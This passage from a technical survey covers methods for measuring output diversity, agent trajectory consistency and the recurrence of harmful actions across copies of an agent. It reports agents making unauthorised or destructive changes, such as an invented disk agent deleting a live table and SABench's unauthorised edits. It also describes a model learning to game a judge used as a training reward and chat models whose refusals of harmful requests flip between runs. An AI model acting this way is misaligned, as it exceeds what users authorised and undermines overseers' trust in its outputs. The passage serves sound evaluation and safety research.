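d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, avoid the need for a judge. In their benchmark, ModeBench, the program that checks an answer also identifies its solution mode, meaning which of the possible solutions it is. In one task, the model colours the points of a network under given rules, and each valid colouring is a mode. In an arithmetic task, a mode is a way of calculating the target number. Rewording an answer can't change its mode.

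Their score is the chance that two correct answers have different modes:

PCMD = 1 − Σ q(c)²

where q(c) is the share of correct answers with mode c. This is 1 minus the agreement probability among correct answers. Unlike a count of different correct answers, it does not rise just because a model is right more often. Suppose two models each divide their correct answers equally between two modes, but one is right 10% of the time and the other always. In eight attempts the first finds 0.67 different solutions on average and the second finds 1.99, while PCMD is 0.5 for both.

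Seven leading models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 99.1% of the problems on the first three difficulty levels. Their average PCMD was only 0.232, so two correct answers from the same model used the same mode about 77% of the time. Among models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, the most varied had a PCMD of 0.570 but answered only 27.3% of its prompts correctly.

Sampling more answers added little variety. When d'Aliberti and colleagues drew 512 answers per problem from GPT-5.6 Sol, the model produced between one and four different results on the Python problems, which allowed several hundred on average. Mixing answers from two models covered more solutions than either model alone, because different models settle on different solutions. These counts are stronger evidence of repetition within a model than the embedding evidence in *Artificial Hivemind*, because they don't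 depend on a similarity threshold. However, they cover only puzzles, algebra and short programs whose solutions a program can identify.

PCMD and effective semantic diversity are also poor measures of shared mistakes. PCMD excludes wrong answers, so two copies that make the same error have no effect on it. A valid solution can still be dangerous, as d'Aliberti and colleagues acknowledge, because the checking program tests only the conditions its designers wrote down.

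### How to validate a judge

No program can identify the meaning of most replies, so an analyst needs people or a model judge. The analyst first writes a definition of what counts as different. When Lee and colleagues simply asked a judge to group solutions by approach, it split them over notation, formatting and extra checking steps. They then added a list of differences to ignore and told the judge to merge groups when in doubt. For the disk agent, the analyst might define a difference only by whether the table ends up deleted, archived or untouched, and tell the judge to ignore tone, length and apologies. Merging doubtful cases would be risky here, because it could hide a deletion among harmless runs. It is safer to have the judge label unclear replies separately and have a person read them.

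People should label a sample before they see the judge's labels, and the analyst should keep this sample separate from the examples used to write the instructions, as Lee and colleagues did. The sample's size limits how precisely the analyst can estimate the judge's accuracy. With 80 pairs and 85% agreement, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 77% to 93%, and it would be wider if it accounted for the similarity among the four pairs from each problem. The analyst should report accuracy for each type of task, because an average can hide a failure like the NoveltyBench classifier's on questions with several correct answers.

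The sample needs hard pairs, such as two differently worded reports of the same deletion or two nearly identical replies, one of which contains the word "not". Easy pairs can make a judge look better than it is. In Lee and colleagues' sample of 80 pairs, GPT-5.2 scored 85%, making 12 errors. Only 2 of these were among the 64 pairs on which the two annotators agreed, and the other 10 were among the 16 on which they disagreed. On those 16, it matched the researchers' final decision 6 times, fewer than a coin toss would on average. Disputed pairs have no clear right answer, but an analyst should not treat the judge's labels on them as settled.

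Lee and colleagues reran their analysis of one set of trained models with a judge from another developer, Claude Sonnet 5. Claude also scored 85%, but it made 7 errors on the clear pairs and 5 on the disputed ones. With either judge, the number of approaches fell after every kind of training. However, the reward for varied equations ranked first among the training methods with GPT-5.2 and last with Claude. The overall decline is therefore well supported, but the ranking of the methods depends on the choice of judge.

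A judge that works for measurement can fail as a training reward, because training favours any output the judge labels as different. Lee and colleagues used a Qwen judge to reward correct solutions more when few others shared their approach. The number of approaches in 16 correct solutions fell from 2.03 to 1.66 by the Qwen judge's count, and from 2.30 to 1.43 by the count of GPT-5.2, which was not used in training. Training for correctness alone left 1.79 by GPT-5.2's count. The model had apparently learned to write solutions that only the Qwen judge labelled as different. The experiment used a single small model, so larger ones may behave differently, but anyone who trains against a judge should measure the result with another.

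d'Aliberti and colleagues had more success with modes identified by a program. Their method stores one correct example of each mode the model finds and trains on all of them equally, without adding a reward for diversity. On a model with 0.5 billion parameters, it raised the effective number of modes to 1.9 times that of ordinary training, and the rate of success within eight attempts rose by 90%. An agent's environment sometimes allows a similar check. A database query can establish whether the table still exists, however the agent describes what it did.

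## Comparing what agents do across runs

A trajectory is the ordered record of an agent's actions and observations in one run. Two trajectories almost never match in full, because they contain free text and tool output as well as decisions, so an analyst has to simplify each one before comparing them. The table shows five ways to do this for a run in which the disk-cleaning agent deletes an unused test table.

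| What the analyst keeps | How the run then looks |
|---|---|
| Tool names | check disk, list tables, delete table, send report |
| Tool names with arguments | the same list, plus details such as "table: test orders" |
| Features of the whole run | 4 calls, no errors, 25% of calls delete something |
| Clustered states | state 3, state 7, state 2, state 5 |
| Final state of the environment | the test table is gone and every other table is unchanged |

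Tool names alone don't show which table an agent deleted. The final state does, but it doesn't show whether the agent first checked who owned the table.

### Tool sequences and arguments

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, scores tool names and arguments separately. Tool-sequence similarity uses edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one list of tool names into another:

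sequence similarity = 1 − (edit distance) / (number of calls in the longer run)

Argument consistency compares the first call of one run with the first call of the other, the second with the second, and so on. At each step, it measures the overlap between the two sets of argument values:

argument consistency = (values that both calls contain) / (different values in either call)

A step scores 0 if the two runs call different tools. The score for two runs is the average over the steps that both reach. With more than two runs, Yagubyan averages over all pairs.

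Here are two invented four-step runs of the disk agent:

| Step | Run A | Run B | Argument overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | check disk (server: db1) | the same | 1/1 |
| 2 | list tables (server: db1, sort: size) | the same | 2/2 |
| 3 | delete table (server: db1, table: test orders) | delete table (server: db1, table: live orders) | 1/3 |
| 4 | send report (to: operations) | the same | 1/1 |

The tool names match at every step, so the edit distance is 0 and the sequence similarity is 1. The argument consistency is (1 + 1 + 0.33 + 1) / 4 = 0.83. Both scores are high, although run A removed test data and run B removed the customers' orders.

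The next table compares run A with run B and with three harmless variations on run A.

| Run compared with A | Sequence similarity | Argument consistency | Table deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: deletes the live table | 1.00 | 0.83 | live |
| C: sorts the list by date instead of size | 1.00 | 0.83 | test |
| D: lists the tables before checking the disk | 0.50 | 0.50 | test |
| E: repeats the disk check after a timeout | 0.80 | 0.25 | test |

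Run C differs from A in a trivial setting but gets the same scores as B. Runs D and E do the same thing as A but score lower than B. The timeout lowers argument consistency especially sharply because the extra call shifts every later call by one step, so a deletion is scored against a listing and a report against a deletion.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, also use edit distance, but they add a consistency score that ignores order. They calculate how often each run uses each tool and compare the two distributions by their Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the entropy of the average distribution minus the average entropy of the two. The score is 1 minus this divergence. Run D uses the same tools as often as run A, so it scores 1, and run E scores 0.98. The score suits tasks where order is unimportant, but in other tasks it can miss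 a serious difference, such as whether an agent backs up a table before deleting it or only tries to afterwards.

### How similar repeated runs are

Yagubyan ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks at temperature 1, for 1,140 runs in total. The tasks included finding a contact and sending an email, booking meetings, and calculating the value of a product inventory. The ten simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so the environment added no variation.

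The models usually chose the same tools in the same order (average sequence similarity 0.87) but often gave them different arguments (average argument consistency 0.69). Their final replies matched word for word less than 5% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest sequence similarity, at 0.71, while the other five models scored between 0.87 and 0.92. All six models are old, so the pattern may be more informative than the exact figures.

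Vague requests, such as "Get me ready for the investor call", lowered argument consistency to 0.52, compared with 0.72 for more specific tasks. Yagubyan also found that 60% of differences between runs first appeared in the first two calls, and suggests monitoring only those. That advice may not apply to longer tasks. Easy tasks averaged 1.9 calls and hard ones 3.0, so most runs had few later calls in which they could diverge.

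Sequence similarity also had a modest correlation with success, at 0.32. Yagubyan split the combinations of model and task into two halves at a similarity of 0.90. In the upper half, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% in the lower half. The scoring method explains part of the correlation. A run counted as correct only if it called every required tool, so an agent that sometimes skips one will have both a lower similarity and more failures. But an agent that always skips the same required tool would have a similarity of 1 and never succeed.

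### When a different argument matters

Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is benign, because argument consistency correlated only weakly with correctness (0.12, not statistically significant). This is plausible for the tasks in the study, where searching for "Alice" or "alice" finds the same contact and an email can announce a new meeting time in many ways.

The study gives little reason to extend this conclusion to other agents. Only three of its ten tools could change anything, by sending an email, creating a calendar event or creating a note. None could delete or overwrite data, so the experiment had no equivalent of choosing the live table over the test table. The scoring rules as described also did not penalise unnecessary actions, such as an extra email. Even for office tasks, the evidence of no effect is weak. If all 114 combinations of model and task were included, the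 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.07 to 0.30, and its upper end is just below the correlation for sequence similarity.

A newer experiment shows that arguments can matter in office work too. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduced SABench, a set of 201 email, calendar and support-ticket tasks. Each task lists the changes the user has authorised, and a program checks every change the agent makes against that list. Of 2,211 runs by 11 models, 15.2% included an unauthorised change. In one group of tasks, the agent had to pick the right item from several that looked alike, for example by answering the latest request for a document when an older request was also in the inbox. The models made unauthorised changes in 7.8% of these runs. An agent uses the same tool to reply to the wrong email as to the right one, so only the argument that identifies the email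 differs.

Many of these runs would have passed a test that checked only whether the user's goal was met. Of the runs that met the goal, 12.8% also included an unauthorised change. This figure is somewhat inflated because 45 of the tasks were deliberately ambiguous, and no run could fail them. On the other 156 tasks, the figure was 4.1%. Each model attempted each task only once, so the results measure how common these errors are but not whether copies of a model repeat them.

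In *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 judge 343 pairs of calls that used the same tool with different arguments. It labelled 93.9% of the pairs contradictory and 6.1% equivalent. GPT-4.1 may have been too strict, since two calls can do different things without affecting the result, as when runs A and C sort the same list differently. But the finding makes it unsafe to assume that calls with different arguments usually perform the same action.

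A difference in one decisive argument is even harder to notice in long runs. Suppose two runs each make 50 calls and differ only in which table they delete. Their sequence similarity is 1 and their argument consistency is (49 + 0.33) / 50 = 0.99. Raising the alarm threshold to 0.995 would flag this pair, but also a pair that differs only in sort order. It is more useful to separately compare the arguments that determine what a destructive call affects, such as a table name, file path or payment recipient.

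### Features of the whole run

Some methods describe a run by general features such as its length, without comparing individual steps. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (Banerjee and Raichura, 2026) uses 12 such features to describe 9,191 attempts by coding agents to fix software issues. The features include the number of steps, the longest series of identical messages, and the shares of steps that edit files, run tests or produce errors.

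The Behavioral Consistency Metric starts with a classifier that uses features of a run, such as its length and error rate, to predict whether the run succeeded. For each run, SHAP splits the prediction into a contribution from each feature. In a simplified version with two features, a short length might add 0.6 to a run's predicted log-odds of success and a low error rate might add 0.3, which gives the vector (0.6, 0.3). The metric is the cosine similarity between two runs' vectors, averaged over all pairs of runs. A second run with the vector (0.5, 0.4) has a similarity of 0.98 to the first, and a long run with many errors and the vector (−0.6, −0.3) has a similarity of −1 to the first.

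| System | Consistency across all runs | Consistency within one task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.833 | 0.807 | 43% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.766 | 0.564 | 38% |
| Llama, 405 billion parameters | 0.071 | 0.348 | 26% |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 0.065 | 0.305 | 17% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 0.086 | 0.319 | 15% |

Banerjee and Raichura conclude that an agent can behave similarly each time it repeats a task but have no stable approach across tasks, as the Llama systems do. Only the single-task column applies to copies that start from the same context. They also tested GPT-4o, but only four of its tasks had enough repeated attempts.

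The size of the gap between Claude and Llama depends heavily on the method. When Banerjee and Raichura compared the 12 features directly, without the classifier, all six systems scored between 0.28 and 0.54 and the gap disappeared. One possible reason is that SHAP measures contributions relative to the average prediction, so runs that the classifier rates slightly above average can get vectors that point away from those of runs it rates slightly below. The Llama systems also shared a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, so the harness may explain part of the gap.

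The classifier predicted outcomes from these features only moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.690, where 0.5 is chance. Banerjee and Raichura also sorted the runs into three clusters, with success rates of 35%, 18% and 7%. The most successful cluster contained short runs with few errors, and the least successful contained long runs with many. Some of this difference probably reflects the tasks, because a difficult issue makes a run both longer and more likely to fail. Banerjee and Raichura used three clusters to bring out another type of behaviour, although two scored better on a standard measure of how well clusters separate.

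A feature that predicts success for one agent may predict failure for another. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, examined 64,380 coding runs from 126 combinations of model and harness. In 47 combinations, runs with fewer errors were more likely to succeed, while in 48 they were less likely to. Their explanation is that a series of errors can mean one agent is stuck but another is steadily testing repairs. Some features were more dependable. For example, shorter runs were associated with success in at least 88% of combinations. Even so, analysts should check these patterns on the agent they are studying.

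Analysts also have to remove the effects of the task and the harness before attributing a feature to a model. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* for 27,803 runs by 80 models in 50 harnesses. They estimated how much each task and harness raised or lowered a feature on average and subtracted those amounts. They then kept only features that were stable within a task, ranked models similarly on different tasks and varied enough between models. Only 79 of 318 features met all three criteria, which suggests that a feature can describe a particular run accurately and will still often be a poor description of the model's general habits.

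None of these features would distinguish run A from run B, because both have the same length, number of errors and share of deletions.

### Paths through clustered states

Another method groups individual steps and treats each run as a path through the groups. *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) embeds every action and every response from the environment, and joins the two vectors for each step. HDBSCAN, a clustering method that looks for dense regions, then groups similar steps from all runs of a task into states. Steps that fit no cluster go into a single outlier state. Each run becomes a sequence of states, and together the runs form a graph whose lines connect consecutive states.

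The method builds on *TopoCurate* (2026), which merges runs into the same kind of graph to select training data. *RewardFlow* (2026) found that successful and failed runs often reach the same intermediate states, so the graph can help locate where they diverge.

Gill and colleagues tested whether these paths predict success. They used three benchmarks and three models, with 50 runs per task, and excluded tasks on which a model always succeeded or always failed. For each task, they trained a simple classifier on about 33 labelled runs and tested it on the rest. The table gives the range of AUROC values across the three models. In the first column of results, the classifier used only which states a run visited and how often. In the second, it also used pairs of consecutive states.

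| Benchmark | States visited | States and consecutive pairs |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 0.86–0.92 | 0.87–0.92 |
| BFCLv3 (calling software functions) | 0.86–0.91 | 0.85–0.95 |
| AgentClinic (medical diagnosis) | 0.69–0.79 | 0.68–0.78 |

The states clearly carry information about the outcome, but their order usually added little. A classifier that averaged all of a run's embeddings into one vector, which discards their order, did about as well, with values from 0.77 to 0.93. Averaging therefore does not always remove the information needed to tell runs apart. However, successful and failed runs in these benchmarks may differ at many steps. Nobody has shown that the same classifiers would detect a harmful run that differs from a harmless one at a single step.

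The prediction also depends on labels, because clustering alone does not show which paths lead to success. A state may also mix steps with opposite consequences. For example, the calls that delete the test table and the live table differ by one word, so their embeddings are probably close and may fall into the same state. The database's responses might separate the two calls if they included, say, the number of deleted rows.

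Clustering parameters also determine which actions can form their own state. Gill and colleagues required at least five steps per cluster. In the original ten runs, the disk agent deleted the table six times, asked the owner three times and archived the table once. If each run contributed one such step, only the deletions could form their own state. The other four steps would go into the outlier state or join another cluster. If only one run in 50 deleted the table, the deletion would not get its own state. Lowering the minimum size would keep rare actions separate but would also turn more chance differences in wording into separate states. An analyst should therefore repeat the clustering with several settings and search for known dangerous actions directly instead of relying on clustering to find them.

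### Adding up disagreement over a run

Recursive semantic divergence, the measure that Abichandani and colleagues propose, compares two runs step by step and gives less weight to later steps. A judge assigns each pair of actions a distance of 0 if they are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 if the relation is unclear. The divergence from a given state s is the average total over pairs of independent runs that start there:

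U(s) = E[ Σ γ^t × d(a(t), a′(t)) ]

a(t) and a′(t) are the two runs' actions at step t, counting from 0, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1, which Abichandani and colleagues set to 0.8. They call the measure recursive because the divergence from one step onward equals the disagreement at that step plus γ times the divergence from the next step onward. This lets them train a small neural network to estimate the divergence using the conversation so far, without running the agent again.

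Runs A and B differ only at the third step, so their total is 0.8² × 1 = 0.64. Runs A and D disagree at the first two steps, which gives 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. Run E disagrees with A at every step after the first until A ends, which gives 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95. The harmless reordering and the repeated call therefore each count about three times as much as deleting the wrong table. Abichandani and colleagues give a similar example, where one run books a hotel and then a flight, and another books the flight first. Their method counts both steps as contradictions, although the runs end with the same bookings.

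The discount also reduces the weight of late decisions. A contradiction at the twentieth step contributes only 0.8¹⁹, or about 0.014. Starting the comparison just before the decision restores its full weight, but the analyst has to know where the decision is.

Abichandani and colleagues used the estimated divergence as a training penalty for small Qwen models. They measured how much the agents' progress varied over eight attempts at each task, relative to its average. This variation fell by up to 50.5% in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark, and rose by 14.2% in the other. On one task in that combination, average progress dropped from 0.375 to 0.125, so training had made failure more frequent. They acknowledge that the measure, like semantic entropy, cannot distinguish consistent failure from consistent success. They also tested the models in the main experiment on only eight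 tasks per benchmark.

The choice of judge matters for tool calls. GPT-4.1 agreed with four other language models on 95% to 98% of sampled pairs, but on only 41.6% with a version of DeBERTa, the entailment classifier that Kuhn and colleagues used to group short answers for semantic entropy. A classifier that works well on sentences may therefore be unsuitable for commands.

### Labelling runs by consequence first

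To forecast harm, it is better to group runs first by what each one changed. The path each run took can then help explain why harmful runs differ from harmless ones. Grouping by path first may split the same harmful outcome across several groups, which would make the runs seem to agree less than they do.

Many benchmarks judge agents by the final state of a database because several sequences of calls can satisfy the same request, as *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) explains. *Agent-Diff* (2026) compares the environment before and after a run and lists everything the agent added, deleted or updated. A run fails if it makes any change the task does not call for. *ComplexMCP* (2026) separately measures how much of the task the agent completed and how much it changed that should have stayed the same. Separate measures are more useful for studying harm because they distinguish failing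 to finish a task from causing damage.

SABench turns the comparison into a simple rule:

unauthorised changes = changes the agent made − changes the task allows

The minus sign here means removing the allowed changes from the set. Suppose the disk task allows the agent to delete test tables and send a report. Runs A, C, D and E then have no unauthorised changes and run B has one, so the harmless reordering and the timeout are grouped with run A, while run B is in a separate group.

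Comparing final states still misses some consequences, such as when an agent sends confidential data to an outsider, or deletes a table and restores it an hour later. SABench catches unauthorised emails because its program examines every successful change in the agent's log and marks those that reach people outside the organisation. But it ignores actions that only read data, and it records which fields a change affects but not their new values. An agent that moves the right meeting to the wrong time would pass this check, although a separate check of the task's goal might catch the error.

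SABench also ignores failed calls. If a server is offline when one copy tries to delete the live table, the table survives, but another copy may succeed an hour later. To forecast what other copies will do, the analyst should record attempted harm separately from actual harm, because attempts are evidence about the agent's choices, while actual harm also depends on permissions, backups and luck.

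Tools and environments can also create differences between runs that look like the agent's choices. One run may retry because of a timeout, or choose another table because a colleague changed the database. To isolate the agent's choices, the analyst can restore the same snapshot of the environment before each run and use recorded tool responses, much as Yagubyan used tools with fixed outputs. The analyst can instead give every copy the same history up to the decision and sample only the next action. Copies in real use face timeouts and changing databases, so an estimate of the overall harm rate should come from runs that include them.

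SABench does not measure how serious an unauthorised change is. Rabanser and colleagues assign weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 to violations of low, medium and high severity, and use the most severe violation in each run. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. For the same reason, one harmful action should be enough to label a run harmful.

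With thousands of runs, judging each one may be too expensive. In *Semantic Feature Analysis*, David, Mulian and colleagues (2026) describe a shortcut for repeated runs of one task. They cluster the outputs of each part of an agent's workflow, and a person or a model decides once which cluster is desirable. Every run in a cluster then gets the same label. Their experiments did not test this shortcut because they used benchmark labels. The shortcut is risky when a cluster could contain both deletions of test data and deletions of live data. Checking the environment's state is safer where possible.

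After labelling the consequences, the analyst can compare paths within and between labels. It helps to ignore retries and the order of independent calls, but keep the targets of destructive calls. Suppose that in the original ten runs, five copies looked up the table's owner and five did not. If one copy in the first group deleted the table and all five in the second did, the harm rates would be 0.2 and 1. A missing lookup would then be a plausible warning sign, and the company could require one before any deletion.

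Such a pattern can easily arise by chance when an analyst searches through many features of a few runs. David and colleagues guard against this by training a decision tree on the features and testing it on unseen runs. If the tree's F1 score, averaged over the outcome groups, is below 0.6, they do not use the features to change the agent's instructions. A path feature for the disk agent needs the same kind of test on new runs. Even if it passes, it may be correlated with the decision without causing it, so the company should also check whether requiring the lookup reduces deletions.

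## Estimating how often a harmful action recurs across copies

When one copy of the disk agent has deleted another team's table, the company needs to know whether its other copies will do the same. The recurrence probability is the chance that a second copy in the same context repeats the harm. It depends on the overall harm rate and on how concentrated the harm is in particular contexts.

### From the harm rate to recurrence

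Let p be the chance that a run in a given context is harmful. It varies between contexts, and its mean, m, is the overall harm rate. If two copies in the same context sample independently, both take the harmful action with probability p². The average of this over all contexts is E[p²]. The first copy takes the action with probability m, so

recurrence probability = E[p²] / m

The intraclass correlation r measures how much p varies between contexts:

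r = Var(p) / (m(1 − m))

The denominator is the total variance of outcomes that score 1 for harm and 0 for anything else, so r is the share of that variance that comes from differences between contexts. Since Var(p) = E[p²] − m², E[p²] equals m² + r × m(1 − m), and dividing by m gives

recurrence probability = m + r(1 − m)

If r is 0, every context is equally risky, so the first copy's action gives no information about the second's. If r is 1, each context either always or never leads to harm, so the second copy always repeats what the first did.

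### Three models with the same harm rate

Suppose three models each take a harmful action in 1% of runs. The even model takes it with probability p = 0.01 in every context. The coin-flip model has p = 0.5 in 2% of contexts and is harmless in the rest. The all-or-nothing model has p = 1 in 1% of contexts and is harmless in the rest.

For the coin-flip model, E[p²] is 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005, and dividing by 0.01 gives a recurrence probability of 50%. The last column of the table shows results for 1,000 copies all working in one randomly chosen context. With N copies, the standard deviation of the number of harmful runs is √(N × m(1 − m) × (1 + (N − 1)r)).

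| Model | r | Recurrence | Entropy, all contexts pooled (bits) | Agreement within a context | Harmful runs among 1,000 copies (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0 | 1% | 0.081 | 98% | 10 ± 3 |
| Coin-flip | 0.49 | 50% | 0.081 | 99% | 10 ± 70 |
| All-or-nothing | 1 | 100% | 0.081 | 100% | 10 ± 99 |

The even model almost always produces a handful of harmful runs. The all-or-nothing model produces none 99 times out of 100, and the other time all 1,000 copies do harm. A company could perhaps repair ten deleted tables one by one, but it would need a different plan to repair a thousand.

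If each copy works in its own randomly chosen context, this difference disappears and the standard deviation is about 3 for all three models. Recurrence therefore matters most when many copies receive the same input, such as a faulty instruction that the company sends to all of them.

Entropy pooled over contexts is the same for all three models because it depends only on the overall harm rate. Calculating entropy within each context and then averaging separates the models (0.081, 0.020 and 0 bits), but like semantic entropy, it gives p = 0.1 and p = 0.9 the same score. The agreement probability is no better, since it stays between 98% and 100% in the table, and nearly all the agreeing pairs consist of two harmless runs.

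### Estimating recurrence from repeated runs

The analyst can't observe p directly and has to estimate it from repeated runs:

1. Decide which action counts as harmful before looking at any runs, and label it by its consequences where possible.
2. Draw contexts at random from those the copies will meet in use. If the contexts were written to provoke harm, the estimate will apply only to provocative contexts.
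3. Run each context n times, at least twice, with the model version, temperature, tools and instructions of the real deployment. Restore the environment before each run.
4. Count the harmful runs, k, in each context and calculate

recurrence estimate = Σ k(k − 1) / ((n − 1) Σ k)

For each harmful run, the formula computes the share of the other n − 1 runs in the same context that were also harmful, then averages these shares over all harmful runs. Suppose three contexts have 4, 1 and 0 harmful runs out of 5 each. For each of the four harmful runs in the first context, three of the other four runs were also harmful, so the share is 3/4. The single harmful run in the second context has a share of 0. The estimate is (4 × 3/4 + 1 × 0) / 5 = 0.6.

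The formula works because k averages np, and k(k − 1) averages n(n − 1)p² when the runs are independent. Estimating p² as (k/n)², the squared share of harmful runs, would also count each run as paired with itself. With three runs per context, this mistake would give the even model a recurrence of about 34% instead of 1%.

If the number of runs differs between contexts, the analyst divides each k(k − 1) by that context's n − 1 before summing. Contexts without a harmful run add nothing to either sum, so they affect the estimated harm rate but not the estimated recurrence.

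### Dividing a budget between contexts and runs

If the only goal is to estimate the harm rate, more contexts are better than more runs per context. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) show in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* that with a fixed total number of runs, the error is smallest with one run in each of as many contexts as possible. With 1,000 runs of the coin-flip model, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points for one run in each of 1,000 contexts and 0.7 for ten runs in each of 100 contexts.

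New contexts can cost more than new runs, especially when someone has to build a simulated server for each. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, derive the best number of runs per context for this case. In terms of r, it is

n = √( ((1 − r) / r) × (cost of a context / cost of a run) )

If r is 0.5 and a context costs 25 times as much as a run, the best number is 5.

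Both rules minimise the error in an average score, but estimating recurrence requires at least two runs in a context, and most of the information comes from the few contexts where harm occurs. Working in two stages is therefore more efficient. Suppose the analyst runs 1,000 contexts once each, then does ten more runs of each context that produced harm. All three models would produce about ten harmful runs in the first stage, which leads to about 100 reruns. About 1 of those reruns would be harmful for the even model, 50 for the coin-flip model and 100 for the all-or-nothing model, so the share of harmful reruns directly estimates recurrence.

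The two stages take 1,100 runs in total. Under the all-or-nothing model, using the same number of runs to test 110 contexts ten times each would miss every harmful context about a third of the time. If the first stage uses several runs per context, the analyst should weight each context's rerun result by its number of harmful runs in that stage. Otherwise, contexts that rarely lead to harm will count too much.

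### Intervals, zero counts and wrong labels

Runs from the same context are not independent evidence about other contexts, so a confidence interval has to treat the context as the sampling unit. The analyst randomly draws as many contexts as the original sample had, with replacement, keeps all the runs of each drawn context together and recalculates the estimate. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Zhou and colleagues found that pooling five runs per coding problem, as if all runs were independent, made intervals for predicting scores on new problems about half as wide as they should be.

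If a run in a given context is harmful with probability p, the chance that n independent runs are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is about 5% when p = 3/n, so an analyst who sees n harmless runs and no harmful ones can be 95% confident that p is below roughly 3/n. After thirty harmless runs, the harm rate in that context could still be as high as 10%, which would mean about 100 harmful runs among 1,000 copies.

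When this bound is used for the harm rate across contexts, n should be the number of contexts, however many runs each has. An analyst who runs the all-or-nothing model ten times in each of 100 contexts will see no harm 37% of the time. Treating a result with no harm as 1,000 independent runs would give an upper bound of 0.3%, which is below the true rate of 1%. Using n = 100 gives a bound of 3%. A test with no harmful runs also can't estimate recurrence, because both sums in the formula are zero.

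Labelling errors can raise or lower the estimate. If a judge randomly mislabels 1% of the all-or-nothing model's harmless runs as harmful, the estimated recurrence falls from 100% to 51%, because about half the runs labelled harmful are then false alarms, which rarely recur. If the judge instead labels every run of the even model as harmful in 1% of contexts, and labels the runs in all other contexts correctly, the estimate rises from 1% to 51%.

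In both cases, every run is labelled harmful in 1% of contexts, and one run in a hundred is labelled harmful in the rest. The labels alone can't distinguish the two cases, so a person has to read the runs that the judge labelled harmful, which are usually few when harm is rare. It also helps to read the runs labelled harmless in the same contexts, because a judge that randomly misses half of all harmful runs would reduce the all-or-nothing model's estimate to 50%.

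### Refusals that change from run to run

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested how consistently four chat models refuse harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B each answered 876 prompts under 20 settings, which combined four temperatures with five random seeds. Claude 3.5 Haiku then labelled all 70,080 answers as refusal, partial compliance or compliance.

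On average, 24.9% of prompts received more than one label across the 20 settings, ranging from 18.4% for Gemma to 27.7% for Qwen 3. Much of the change was between refusal and partial compliance. The share of prompts that changed label fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial compliance as compliance, and to 11.4% when Larsen counted it as refusal.

Temperature explains some of the variation. When only the seed changed, an average of 7.8% of prompts changed label at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. The subject of the request mattered too. Among requests for copyrighted material, 89.3% got their most common label in fewer than 16 of the 20 settings, while none of the 15 prompts about self-harm did.

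The share of prompts whose label changes between runs is not a recurrence probability, and it can rank models in the opposite order. With 20 runs per context, the label would change in 18% of contexts for the even model, 2% for the coin-flip model and none for the all-or-nothing model. This measure also counts a prompt with one compliance in 20 runs the same as a prompt with ten.

Larsen found that among the 454 combinations of prompt and model with at least one compliant answer, the median expected number of attempts before the model complied was two. This corresponds to a compliance rate of about one half, so compliance was concentrated in a minority of prompts. A second copy given one of these prompts would probably be much more likely to comply than the overall rate suggests.

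Larsen recommends at least three samples per prompt, because the majority label of three runs matched the majority label of all 20 for about 95% of prompts. Three samples are too few to forecast rare harm. If a model complies with a prompt 5% of the time, the majority label is "refusal", yet 1,000 copies given that prompt would comply about 50 times. Even if the model complied 63% of the time, three runs would all be refusals about 5% of the time.

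The judge caused at least 9 of the 81 label changes for Qwen 2.5 at temperature 0. The model gave five identical answers to each of 154 prompts, and the judge labelled 9 of these sets inconsistently. For Llama, the judge was inconsistent on only 1 of 643 such sets. The study also covers only small models that answer requests in text, so it is weak evidence about how often larger agents repeat a harmful action.

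### How much agents' results vary between contexts

Most published intraclass correlations for agents are for success. Mustahsan and colleagues ran agents 64 times per question on GAIA, whose questions require reasoning and tools, and on 50 questions from FRAMES, which require combining several documents. A language model judged the answers. Because the outcomes are binary, the formula for recurrence also applies to failure. The last column of the table combines the published failure rates and correlations.

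| Agent and benchmark | Failure rate | r | Chance that a second copy fails where a first one failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with search, GAIA level 1 | 38% | 0.774 | 86% |
| GPT-5 with search, GAIA level 3 | 56% | 0.629 | 84% |
| GPT-4o with search, GAIA level 3 | 93% | 0.304 | 95% |
| GPT-5 with search, FRAMES | 23% | 0.496 | 61% |
| GPT-4o with search, FRAMES | 36% | 0.735 | 83% |

GPT-4o on level 3 has the lowest correlation in the table and the highest recurrence, because it fails on almost every question. A low correlation therefore does not mean that a failure is unlikely to recur in other copies. When failures are rare (m is close to zero), recurrence is approximately r.

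Testing with too few runs overestimates r. For GPT-4o on level 3, the estimate was 0.428 with two runs per question and 0.304 with 64. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate the variance between questions from each question's average score, which still contains random variation between runs. Zhou and colleagues subtract that variation, which removes most of the overestimate. Their correlations, from five runs of each of 16 models on 99 coding problems, ranged from 0.59 to 0.95. The models gave single answers without an agent's tools, most of them at a low temperature of 0.3, which probably raised the correlations.

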